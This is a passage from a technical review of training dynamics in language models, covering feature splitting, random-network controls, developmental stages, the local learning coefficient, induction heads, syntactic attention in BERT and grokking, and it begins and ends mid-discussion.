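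Ge and colleagues found something like decoupling in their results. Features 66688, 53542 and 42307 all respond to long passages of repeated text, but each exists for a different stretch of training, with a sudden start and end. Viewed separately, they look like three concepts appearing and at least two disappearing. When Ge and colleagues searched for decoder vectors in similar directions, they found that almost exactly one such feature was active at every checkpoint after step 2,000. Larger dictionaries divided the concept into more pieces. Ge and colleagues think the pieces differ slightly in when they activate, so the splits may reflect real refinement, but dating the concept from the last piece would be a mistake. Splitting may also partly explain the late dates for repeated-sequence features in the larger model, and grouping similar features before dating them would help to test this.

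It is harder to tell whether a feature has rotated or been replaced. Ge and colleagues report that most feature directions before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to those after it, and that later rotation was much slower. But these features only began to form around that step, so their earlier decoder vectors were short, and the direction of a very short vector may be mostly noise. Part of the sudden turn may therefore be the feature first appearing rather than rotating. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs.

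### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Even a feature with a clear label may not result from training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. Some random versions were the public checkpoints from step 0, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.

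To score 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of what activated each one, then used that description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated it. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, which removed any consistent link between words and activations.

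A likely reason is that text already has the structure that a sparse autoencoder is designed to find. Each word occurs in only a few places, and a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time. But in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. The score measures how well a description fits, so a feature that responds only to the word *firm* can score well because it is easy to describe.

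At a minimum, checking features against an untrained network means running the same autoencoder and the same scoring on step 0. Ge and colleagues include that checkpoint in their crosscoders, which let them separate features present at initialisation from those that appeared later. Step 0 alone is a weak control for late checkpoints, because training also changes the overall size of the weights. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights of trained size resembled trained networks more closely than step 0 did. A stronger test is to replace the checkpoint's weights with random ones of the same mean and variance, then compare both how abstract the features are and how well their descriptions fit.

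## How are developmental stages found?

A single feature can form at any point in training. Researchers call a stretch of training a *developmental stage* when one kind of change dominates it and it has measurable turning points at either end. Li and colleagues found three such phases in the number of directions a model uses, and Ge and colleagues found a turning point around step 1,000. Methods for finding stages differ mainly in how much the researcher must know in advance about what will change.

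### Bumps, scores and single tokens

The loss curve is the easiest place to look for developmental stages. A change large enough to affect average performance leaves a bump, which appears as a local peak in the curve's slope. Barez and colleagues point out that most changes are too small to leave a bump.

A score that measures one ability is more sensitive than the overall loss. The *in-context learning score* is a model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th. If the losses are 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.9 on the 500th, the score is −0.1. If they later fall to 2.6 and 2.2, it is −0.4. General improvement lowers both losses and mostly cancels out, so the score mainly reflects how much the extra text helps the model. In the models where researchers first used this score, it changed abruptly while induction heads were forming, but the overall loss had only a small bump.

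Researchers can also plot a separate loss curve for each token of a held-out text. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Chang and colleagues did this for one million tokens across five training runs. They recorded when the model learned each token, whether the loss later rose again, and how much the curve varied within and between runs. Some tokens' curves jumped or dropped suddenly at consistent points in different runs, so these changes are unlikely to be due to one particular random seed.

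A *hidden Markov model* can combine many such measurements. It assumes that at each checkpoint the run is in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values for the measurements, and it finds the sequence of states that best fits the data. A switch between states marks a possible stage boundary. The model can also split a gradual trend into separate states, so each boundary should be checked against other evidence.

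### Sudden learning under a smooth average

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, introduced a method called POLCA to recover sudden gains that a smooth average loss conceals. It splits the loss by example and also by direction in weight space. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, the change in loss on an example x is approximately

ΔL(x) ≈ Σ_b (b · ∇L(x)) (b · Δθ) + a second-order correction.

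Each b is one of a set of perpendicular directions, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, and Δθ is the change in the weights. Suppose the loss on x falls by 2 for each unit of movement along b, and training moves the weights 0.05 units in that direction. POLCA attributes a 0.1 reduction in the loss on x to movement along b. Adding up these attributed changes over training gives one curve for each pair of example and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

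Kangaslahti and colleagues used the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply, measured at a series of checkpoints. They discarded any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run, because movement along such directions is mostly oscillation.

POLCA was first tried on a transformer with nine million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well, but it did not separate the tokens that involved carrying a one. These made up only 51% of the purest cluster, compared with 97% when POLCA was used. The comparison favours POLCA somewhat, because it clusters the tokens again for every direction and so has more chances to produce a pure cluster. But one of its top two directions alone gave a cluster with 90% carries, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

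About 36% of POLCA's clusters had their breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, compared with none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so one has to look at the curves themselves to tell whether a change was sudden.

The second test used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions Kangaslahti and colleagues kept, 22 had at least one cluster they could describe with one or two parts of speech. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss for phrases that rename a noun moved the opposite way from the loss for similar-looking phrases in lists, so learning one seems to have interfered with learning the other.

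POLCA needs closely spaced checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment) and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. Pythia's public checkpoints are probably too far apart for POLCA's approximation to hold.

### Is sudden emergence an artefact of the metric?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as language models got larger. The following year, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A plot of the score would make the ability seem to appear suddenly, even though the model's accuracy on each token rose steadily.

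Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some of the reported cases. But researchers have also found sharp changes within single training runs in continuous measures, losses on single examples, and internal representations. Barez and colleagues cite POLCA as part of this evidence, and the objection about all-or-nothing scoring does not apply to it because it works with the loss itself.

Internal measurements can create false jumps. For example, the L1 penalty in a crosscoder can hide a feature while it is still weak, so that the feature seems to appear suddenly. The scale of the time axis also affects how sudden a change looks. On a plot of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, a change between steps 1,000 and 2,000 looks sudden if the axis is linear and gradual if it is logarithmic.

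A sharp change in behaviour can also be real even if no part of the network changed sharply. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads developed gradually but together produced an abrupt transition. Rescoring an ability with a continuous measure is therefore a good test of whether the behaviour changed suddenly, but it doesn't show what happened inside the network.

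### Developmental interpretability

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed organising interpretability around these transitions. Its working hypothesis is that enough of a network's structure forms during transitions for researchers to understand the trained network by studying each transition in turn, much as biologists explain an organism by studying how its embryo develops.

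They also listed ways this could fail. Transitions might account for only a small part of what a network learns, or happen too often for anyone to sort through them. Each one might involve most of the network, or they might be too isolated from one another to add up to an account of the whole. POLCA's results make the possibility of too many transitions more worrying, since even a small model had interpretable clusters along most of the directions examined.

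The programme takes its mathematics from *singular learning theory*, founded by Sumio Watanabe. Roughly speaking, a model is singular if its weights can change in many ways without changing the function it computes, which is true of neural networks. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. After n examples, the distribution concentrates in the region of weights with the lowest *free energy*, which is approximately

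F = nL + λ ln n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region and λ measures the region's complexity.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and a complexity of 10, while region B has a loss of 0.49 and a complexity of 30. With n examples, choosing B over A lowers the total loss by 0.01n but raises the complexity penalty by 20 ln n. At 1,000 examples, the loss falls by 10 and the penalty rises by 138, so the distribution strongly favors A. The two changes balance at about 19,800 examples, and beyond that point the distribution moves to B. The learner has then switched from a simple solution to a more accurate and more complex one, even though the regions themselves haven't changed.

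Ordinary training follows a single set of weights, so Watanabe's account of transitions may not apply to it. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but conjecture that most transitions seen in training are also transitions in Watanabe's sense, because the shape of the loss surface governs both. In a review of the proposal, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called the link between Bayesian inference and gradient descent one of two missing pieces in the theory. She also doubted that transitions should be the central object of study, since the theory might explain why networks generalise whether or not they learn in stages.

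### What the local learning coefficient measures

The λ in the free energy formula is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by the volume of nearby weights that are almost as good as the best ones. Take a minimum of the loss, allow the loss to rise by a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights that stay within it. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and in the simplest case

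V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

With two weights, the volume is an area. The next table gives the areas for four simple loss functions with a minimum at zero, counting only weights within a distance of 1 of the minimum.

| Loss | Low-loss region | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | Disc | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
| 100w₁² + w₂² | Narrow ellipse | 0.0031 | 0.000031 | 1 |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | Strip | 0.28 | 0.028 | ½ |
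| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | Rounded square | 0.37 | 0.037 | ½ |

For the first function, the region is a disc of radius √ε, so its area is πε. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller, so the exponent is 1. For the third function, only the sum of the weights matters. One weight can rise while the other falls by the same amount, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller then makes the area only 10 times smaller.

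Each direction in which the loss rises as a square adds ½ to the LLC, each direction in which it rises as a fourth power adds ¼, and each direction in which it stays constant adds nothing. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of directions that are constrained by the data. Steepness along those directions doesn't affect it, so the second function has the same LLC as the first even though it is 100 times steeper along w₁.

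Nobody can calculate these volumes for a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by random sampling. The sampler starts at a checkpoint w* and repeatedly changes the weights by

Δw = −(η/2) [nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise of variance η.

The first term pushes the weights towards lower loss, the second pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise moves them randomly. The constant η is the step size, while nβ and γ set the strength of the first and second terms. The estimate is nβ times the difference between the average loss over these steps and the loss at the checkpoint.

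A single weight w with loss aw² shows why this works. If we ignore the pull towards the checkpoint, the sampler draws values of w with variance 1/(2nβa). The average loss is then a × 1/(2nβa) = 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives ½, whatever the value of a. Lau and colleagues also tested the estimator on deep linear networks, where the true value is known from theory, and found it accurate.

The definition applies only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one. Researchers apply the estimator to these checkpoints anyway because it gives stable results when γ is large enough, though why it does so is an open question.

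### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout the training of two models, one of them a language model with about three million parameters and two layers of attention heads. They smoothed the language model's LLC curve, measured its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a boundary wherever the slope was approximately zero, which gave five stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure within each stage.

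| Stage | Steps | Behaviour | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions approach the frequencies of token pairs | Removing information about token positions has almost no effect |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Large gains on common sequences of three and four tokens | Removing position information now raises the loss; future induction-circuit heads in the two layers begin to work together |
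| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | No separate change reported | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | In-context learning score drops | Two second-layer heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current token |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

The other model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned *in-context linear regression*. Each input contained several example pairs of x and y generated by a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict y for the next x. The rule changed with each input. In the first stage, up to step 1,000, the model ignored the examples and predicted roughly zero, which is the best answer without them. It learned to use the examples between steps 1,000 and 40,000. Over the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.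 Many weights in its final normalisation layer fell to zero during this period, so its output no longer depended on many of its parameters. Hoogland and colleagues think this partly explains why the LLC fell. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

The stages were fairly reproducible. All five seeds of the language model had the first four stages, although the last stage split further in three of them, and all five seeds of the regression model had the same five stages. The LLC also showed boundaries that were not visible in simpler measures. In the regression model, only two of the four boundaries were clearly visible in the loss, and only one was visible in standard measures of curvature.

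The match between stages and changes in the network is strongest at the end of LM1. The model's predictions came closest to the pair frequencies at about the point where position information began to matter, and the LLC levelled off there too. The match is weaker for the induction circuit, which formed over three stages, so a stage in the LLC curve does not correspond to one mechanism. Since a network changes throughout training, a researcher with enough measurements can find something that changed in almost any interval. For a stricter test, researchers could choose the measurements in advance and check whether their turning points fall closer to the LLC's boundaries than to randomly placed ones.

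The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice of a logarithmic time axis and the threshold for a zero slope. The LLC fell during LM3, and nobody has explained why. Neither the free energy example above nor saddle-to-saddle dynamics predicts this fall, since in both the network moves to more complex solutions.

### From whole models to single heads

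A single number for the whole network can't show where a change happened, so Wang and colleagues restricted the LLC to one attention head at a time by letting the sampler change only that head's weights. They could also restrict the data, for example to computer code. Heads with the same function had similarly shaped LLC curves.

According to Barez and colleagues, the heads with higher values tended to memorise more common token sequences, while those with lower values followed simple rules such as induction or matching brackets. On code, disturbing the first-layer heads that memorised sequences raised the loss much less than disturbing the induction heads. Nobody had to specify the types of head in advance, which is an advantage over scores designed to find one type. But the calculation takes a lot of computation, and Wang and colleagues demonstrated it only on a small two-layer model.

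*Susceptibilities* extend the same approach. In statistical physics, a susceptibility is the rate at which an average quantity responds to a small change in outside conditions. For a neural network, the change is a small shift in the data, and the average is over the weights that the sampler visits around a checkpoint. Baker, Wang and colleagues applied this to small language models in *Structural Inference* (2025), and Gordon and colleagues studied clusters of susceptibilities in 2026. Researchers have since used the LLC and related methods on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on a reward model with nine billion. However, nobody had independently identified a mechanism in those models to check the results against.

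### A test against a known circuit

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested whether the geometry of the loss reflects mechanisms. If it does, components that contribute more to the model's computation should have weights that the data constrain more tightly, and a component's contribution and the constraint on its weights should change at the same time. The test covered all 144 components of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) at all 154 checkpoints.

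The task was to close nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". The finished model did this correctly 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first in 86% of cases.

Ji and colleagues first identified the circuit without using geometry. They zeroed components one at a time, restored them in groups, and used probes and other interventions to determine what each did. They found 26 components that work in five steps: encoding the brackets, tracking those still open, reading off the required type, converting it into a closing bracket, and shaping the final prediction. As a check, they removed the part of the activations that represented the open brackets. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing random parts of the same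 size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

### When the sampler leaves the neighbourhood

Before comparing the circuit with the geometry, Ji and colleagues checked whether the standard sampler stays near the checkpoint. In their first sweep, it moved the weights by a median of 4.8 times their typical size. At the final checkpoint, the average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing at random from the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.8, so the sampler was measuring an almost completely broken model.

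A broken model can still produce a plausible curve. If the sampler always ends up at roughly the same very high loss, subtracting the checkpoint's own loss gives the ordinary loss curve upside down. The estimates for the whole model had a correlation of about 0.99 with its negative task loss, although this explanation fitted less well after step 2,000.

With the standard software's default settings, none of the chains of samples stayed in the region where the model's predictions were preserved. The sampler had begun to fine-tune the model on the test strings, so most of the LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. A pull strong enough to keep the weights nearby left the loss with almost no influence on the samples.

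This does not overturn the results for the three-million-parameter model, where Hoogland and colleagues tuned the sampler separately and found similar turning points across seeds. But it means a smooth, repeatable curve is not enough to show that an estimate is local, so researchers also need to report how far the samples moved and how much the predictions changed.

### Does the geometry locate the mechanism?

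Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the geometry only where predictions were preserved. Their main measure was the *Fisher trace*, the number A such that moving a component's weights a small distance r in a random direction changes the model's predictions by r²A on average. A second measure counts the directions in which the predictions are sensitive beyond some threshold, so it is closer to the LLC. A third, the *gain Fisher*, measures how sensitive the predictions are to rescaling the component's output.

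They compared each measure with the effect of zeroing the component's output. For every component, they took the changes in both from one checkpoint to the next, removed the part explained by the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, and calculated the rank correlation between the remainders. This *partial rank correlation* is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The table gives the medians.

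| Measure | Component's own effect, all 144 | Typical effect across the model | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, other 118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count of sensitive directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

A component's Fisher trace tracked the median effect across the whole model (next column) almost exactly as well as it tracked that component's own effect (0.51), so most of the agreement came from a trend that the components shared. Some of it was specific, since for 82% of components the Fisher trace matched the component's own effect better than it typically matched another component's. But a rise in one head's Fisher trace is weak evidence that this head, and not the rest of the network, has become more important.

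The count was specific to each component, but it failed for the circuit, where the correlation was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew more important by having stronger effects along directions that were already constrained. In the table of two-weight examples, this corresponds to the step from w₁² + w₂² to 100w₁² + w₂², which leaves the LLC at 1. Because of how the LLC is defined, it can miss a mechanism that develops by strengthening existing connections, however good the sampler is.

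The count also never converged to one value. It grew about fourfold each time Ji and colleagues lowered the threshold tenfold, because the model has no clear gap between directions that matter and those that don't. An LLC for a component of this model therefore depends on the chosen measurement precision.

The gain Fisher did far better, but it is nearly an ablation itself, because it measures what happens when the output shrinks or grows slightly. Once Ji and colleagues accounted for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining relationship with the effect of ablation (0.07). Geometry is more useful when nobody knows what to test, since ablating the components is more direct once the task is known.

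These results come from one model and one artificial task, which the model learned gradually and only in part, so they don't show how the measures behave when a circuit forms suddenly. They may also be too favourable. At the final checkpoint, component rankings from an LLC estimate restricted to the safe region had a correlation of 0.64 with those from ablation on the artificial task, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Measuring distances between weights on a different scale raised these correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. A claim that the LLC has located a mechanism therefore has to specify the inputs and the scale, and still needs support from an intervention on the component.

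## How can one show that an internal change produced an ability?

If an attention head and an ability appear at the same checkpoint, the head may have produced the ability, but both could also depend on another change in the network. The head could also be a side effect of training that contributes nothing to the ability. Extra checkpoints may show that the head appeared before the ability, but this can also happen when the head is a side effect.

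Ablating a head shows whether the network depends on it at that checkpoint, but not how the ability arose. The network may have learned the ability another way and only later come to rely on the head. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that a head left over from early training may be so entangled with other components that removing it harms performance, even though a network that never formed the head would manage without it. To find out whether the head's formation produced the ability, researchers have to change whether or when the head forms.

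### Induction heads and the smeared key

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random sequences. After K 3 P K, for example, such a head attends to the 3 and raises the score of 3 as the next token. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict the 3 from word frequencies and has to use the earlier copy.

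The usual circuit needs two layers. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier one. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of the 3 now contains the information that the previous token was K. In the second layer, the query from the second K matches the key at that position.

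Olsson and colleagues compared when induction heads formed with changes in the in-context learning score, which compares the losses on the 500th and 50th tokens. In models with more than one layer, the benefit of the extra context grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. The heads formed in the same period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never gained much from the extra context.

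Individual predictions also changed as one would expect if the model had learned to copy. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". General improvement would not explain this new mistake.

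Olsson and colleagues still listed several reasons for caution. They had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, so events could seem to coincide by chance. The models might also have learned a general ability to combine layers at this point, which would have made induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time.

They therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. In the "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key before it:

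k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The key at the 3 now contains part of the key for K, so a single layer is enough. If induction heads produce the improvement, one-layer models should now show it, and deeper models might show it earlier. Both happened.

The one-layer result is strong evidence against the explanation based on combining layers, since these models have only one layer. But smeared keys help any mechanism that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, not only induction heads. Ablations help separate these possibilities in small models without MLPs, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, and smeared keys made less difference to larger models.

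### Which ability did the heads produce?

The in-context learning score combines every benefit of a longer text, so it doesn't distinguish copying from working out a rule. To complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo", for example, a model has to work out the rule, because the answer isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might also account for most of this more abstract learning.

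Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by removing the training signal for copying. They trained two one-billion-parameter models with Pythia's settings. For one, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the text, which excluded 31.7% of tokens. That model had fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

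A control showed that the choice of tokens mattered. Şahin and colleagues trained another model while ignoring the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it completed 93.5% of random repetitions correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model with no training signal for copying.

On 34 tasks that required an answer from outside the prompt, however, the model with less copying averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one may appear among the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded such examples, the model with less copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time, although the model with less copying never had the abrupt jump in its in-context learning score.

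The abrupt formation of induction heads is therefore not a prerequisite for this kind of learning. Induction heads may still play a part, because some weak ones remained in the experiment. A stricter version that also ignored near-repetitions cut accuracy on repeated sequences by 89%. The resulting model did worse than the ordinary one on 17 of the 24 tasks with a clear difference, but better on 16 of 26 such tasks when the examples excluded the answer. Biderman and colleagues call induction heads a success story for the study of training, but the evidence supports that description much better for copying than for in-context learning as a whole.

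### Why the transition is sudden

The smeared key changed when the transition happened but did not explain why it was abrupt. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied this abruptness in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each input contained two images with randomly assigned labels, followed by an image from one of the same two classes. The model had to give the matching label. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time, because the model was guessing between the two labels, and then rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

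Ordinary ablation was misleading about these heads. Removing any one of the eight second-layer heads barely affected accuracy, and removing even the strongest, Head 3, lowered it by only about one percentage point. Yet Head 3 alone reached about 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together. Singh and colleagues then trained models with only one second-layer head active from the start. Every head could learn the task, but later than the full model did. Head 3 contributed to the ability in the original run, but preventing Head 3 from forming would probably only have delayed the ability.

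To explain the abruptness, they used *clamping*, which fixes some of the network's activations at the values a finished mechanism would produce and lets the rest of the network learn. They applied it throughout training to a model whose only second-layer head was Head 3.

| Parts supplied from the start | Parts left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 steps |
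| First layer's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole first-layer mechanism | Matching and copying | Sharper transition, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |

The circuit therefore has three parts that can each learn fairly smoothly but produce a sudden change when they learn together. As in deep linear networks, each part learns slowly while the others are weak. Suppose the parts have strengths a, b and c, the output is their product abc, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Training changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If a starts at 0.1 but b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or about 90 times faster.

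The sharp transition still occurred with a single second-layer head, so its abruptness must come mainly from the interaction of the three parts. Barez and colleagues attribute the transition to the heads' combined contributions, but these mainly explain why the network can lose one head without much harm.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the three parts could explain changes in timing. Adding more image classes or more labels delayed the transition. The extra classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while the extra labels slowed the learning of copying but not matching. Measuring only the whole head would have shown both delays but not their different causes.

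*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) took the opposite approach with a small transformer whose behaviour could be described with 19 numbers, letting only the three that make up an induction head change during training. The head still formed, slightly earlier than when all 19 could change, so its formation didn't depend on the other 16 changing. In both experiments, researchers had to understand the circuit before they could decide what to hold fixed. Both also used artificial tasks, so neither establishes what delays induction heads in natural text.

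### Suppressing attention to grammar

Chen and colleagues intervened in the training of a more realistic language model, BERT, which learns to fill in missing words. They studied a pattern called *syntactic attention structure*, in which particular heads attend to words that are grammatically linked, such as "ugly" and "nests" in "builds ugly nests". They measured it by inferring a sentence's grammatical links from the attention weights and calculating how many were correct.

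In all three seeds, this score rose sharply while the loss was falling steeply, then levelled off. Soon afterwards, the models improved abruptly on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair of very similar ones. This order fits the idea that the structure produced the ability. But when Chen and colleagues compared seeds, models with more of the structure didn't generally do better on language tests.

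To test the link, they added a term to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_words + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The sum covers pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the words in a pair. A positive λ penalizes this attention, which suppresses the structure, while a negative λ encourages it. The next table gives the results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests on which the models were evaluated after further training on each task.

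| Training | Loss on missing words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the models showed no clear jump in grammatical ability and ended with lower scores. Their loss also rose, so the penalty might have harmed grammar by making the models worse in general. This is less likely because the models with extra structure had a much higher loss still, and their BLiMP score didn't fall.

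Chen and colleagues' results support the claim that this structure contributes to grammatical ability under ordinary training. They conclude that it is necessary, which is too strong if it means that no grammar is possible without it, because the suppressed models scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing would score 0.5. A useful control would be to penalise attention between words that are equally far apart but have no grammatical link.

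The models with brief suppression had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary ones, although the advantage faded with longer training. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure, a different improvement in the models also began earlier, at around step 6,000. The researchers think the structure competes with some other useful strategy. If so, preventing a mechanism from forming also helps competing strategies develop, and the effect on an ability combines the loss of the mechanism with the growth of those strategies.

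### Grokking, step by step

Researchers understand the mechanism behind grokking in much more detail. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all the training sums right, but did well on the rest only after about 10,000 epochs.

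The finished network places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. It uses five *key frequencies*, w = 2πk/113, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, it goes through three steps:

1. The embedding converts a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)).

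For 100 + 20, the correct answer makes a + b − c equal to 113, so every cosine is 1. The wrong answer 15 has a cosine of 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one about 1.4, which is why the network benefits from using several frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any key frequency raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%.

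They used the same operations to define two progress measures. The *restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed. This loss stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm.

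| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new examples | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays high | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

Both measures were therefore changing for thousands of epochs before the network did well on new examples. They are better evidence than a correlation between two curves because each involves an ablation at every checkpoint. The restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the final jump probably came partly from further improvement in the algorithm, not only from the removal of memorised answers.

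Nanda and colleagues also varied weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the weights a little at every training step. With less of it, grokking took much longer, and without any regularisation it didn't happen. This shows that grokking needs some regularisation in their setup. But weight decay may help both to form the algorithm and to remove memorised answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the delay came from slowing each process.

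Nanda and colleagues could calculate these two measures only after analysing the finished network, because they needed to know its key frequencies. Researchers can use the measures to explain the transition afterwards, but not to predict when it will happen. A more general measure, how concentrated the weights are in a few frequencies, doesn't require knowing which ones, but it rose sharply only during cleanup, when the loss on new examples was already dropping.

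Even the general measure depends on the researcher having found the right description of the algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies when analysed in the same way as networks trained on addition. The pattern became simple under the form of Fourier analysis that suits multiplication. The network can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5. A progress measure designed for addition would miss this mechanism as it formed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that different training settings can produce different circuits even for addition, so a measure from one network may not suit another.

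### Starting again from one checkpoint

When researchers change the architecture or the loss from the first training step, it is hard to tell when the change had its effect. In a *forked run*, they instead continue training from one checkpoint two or more times and vary a single factor. The continuations share the same history, so any difference between them must come from that factor or from chance after the fork.

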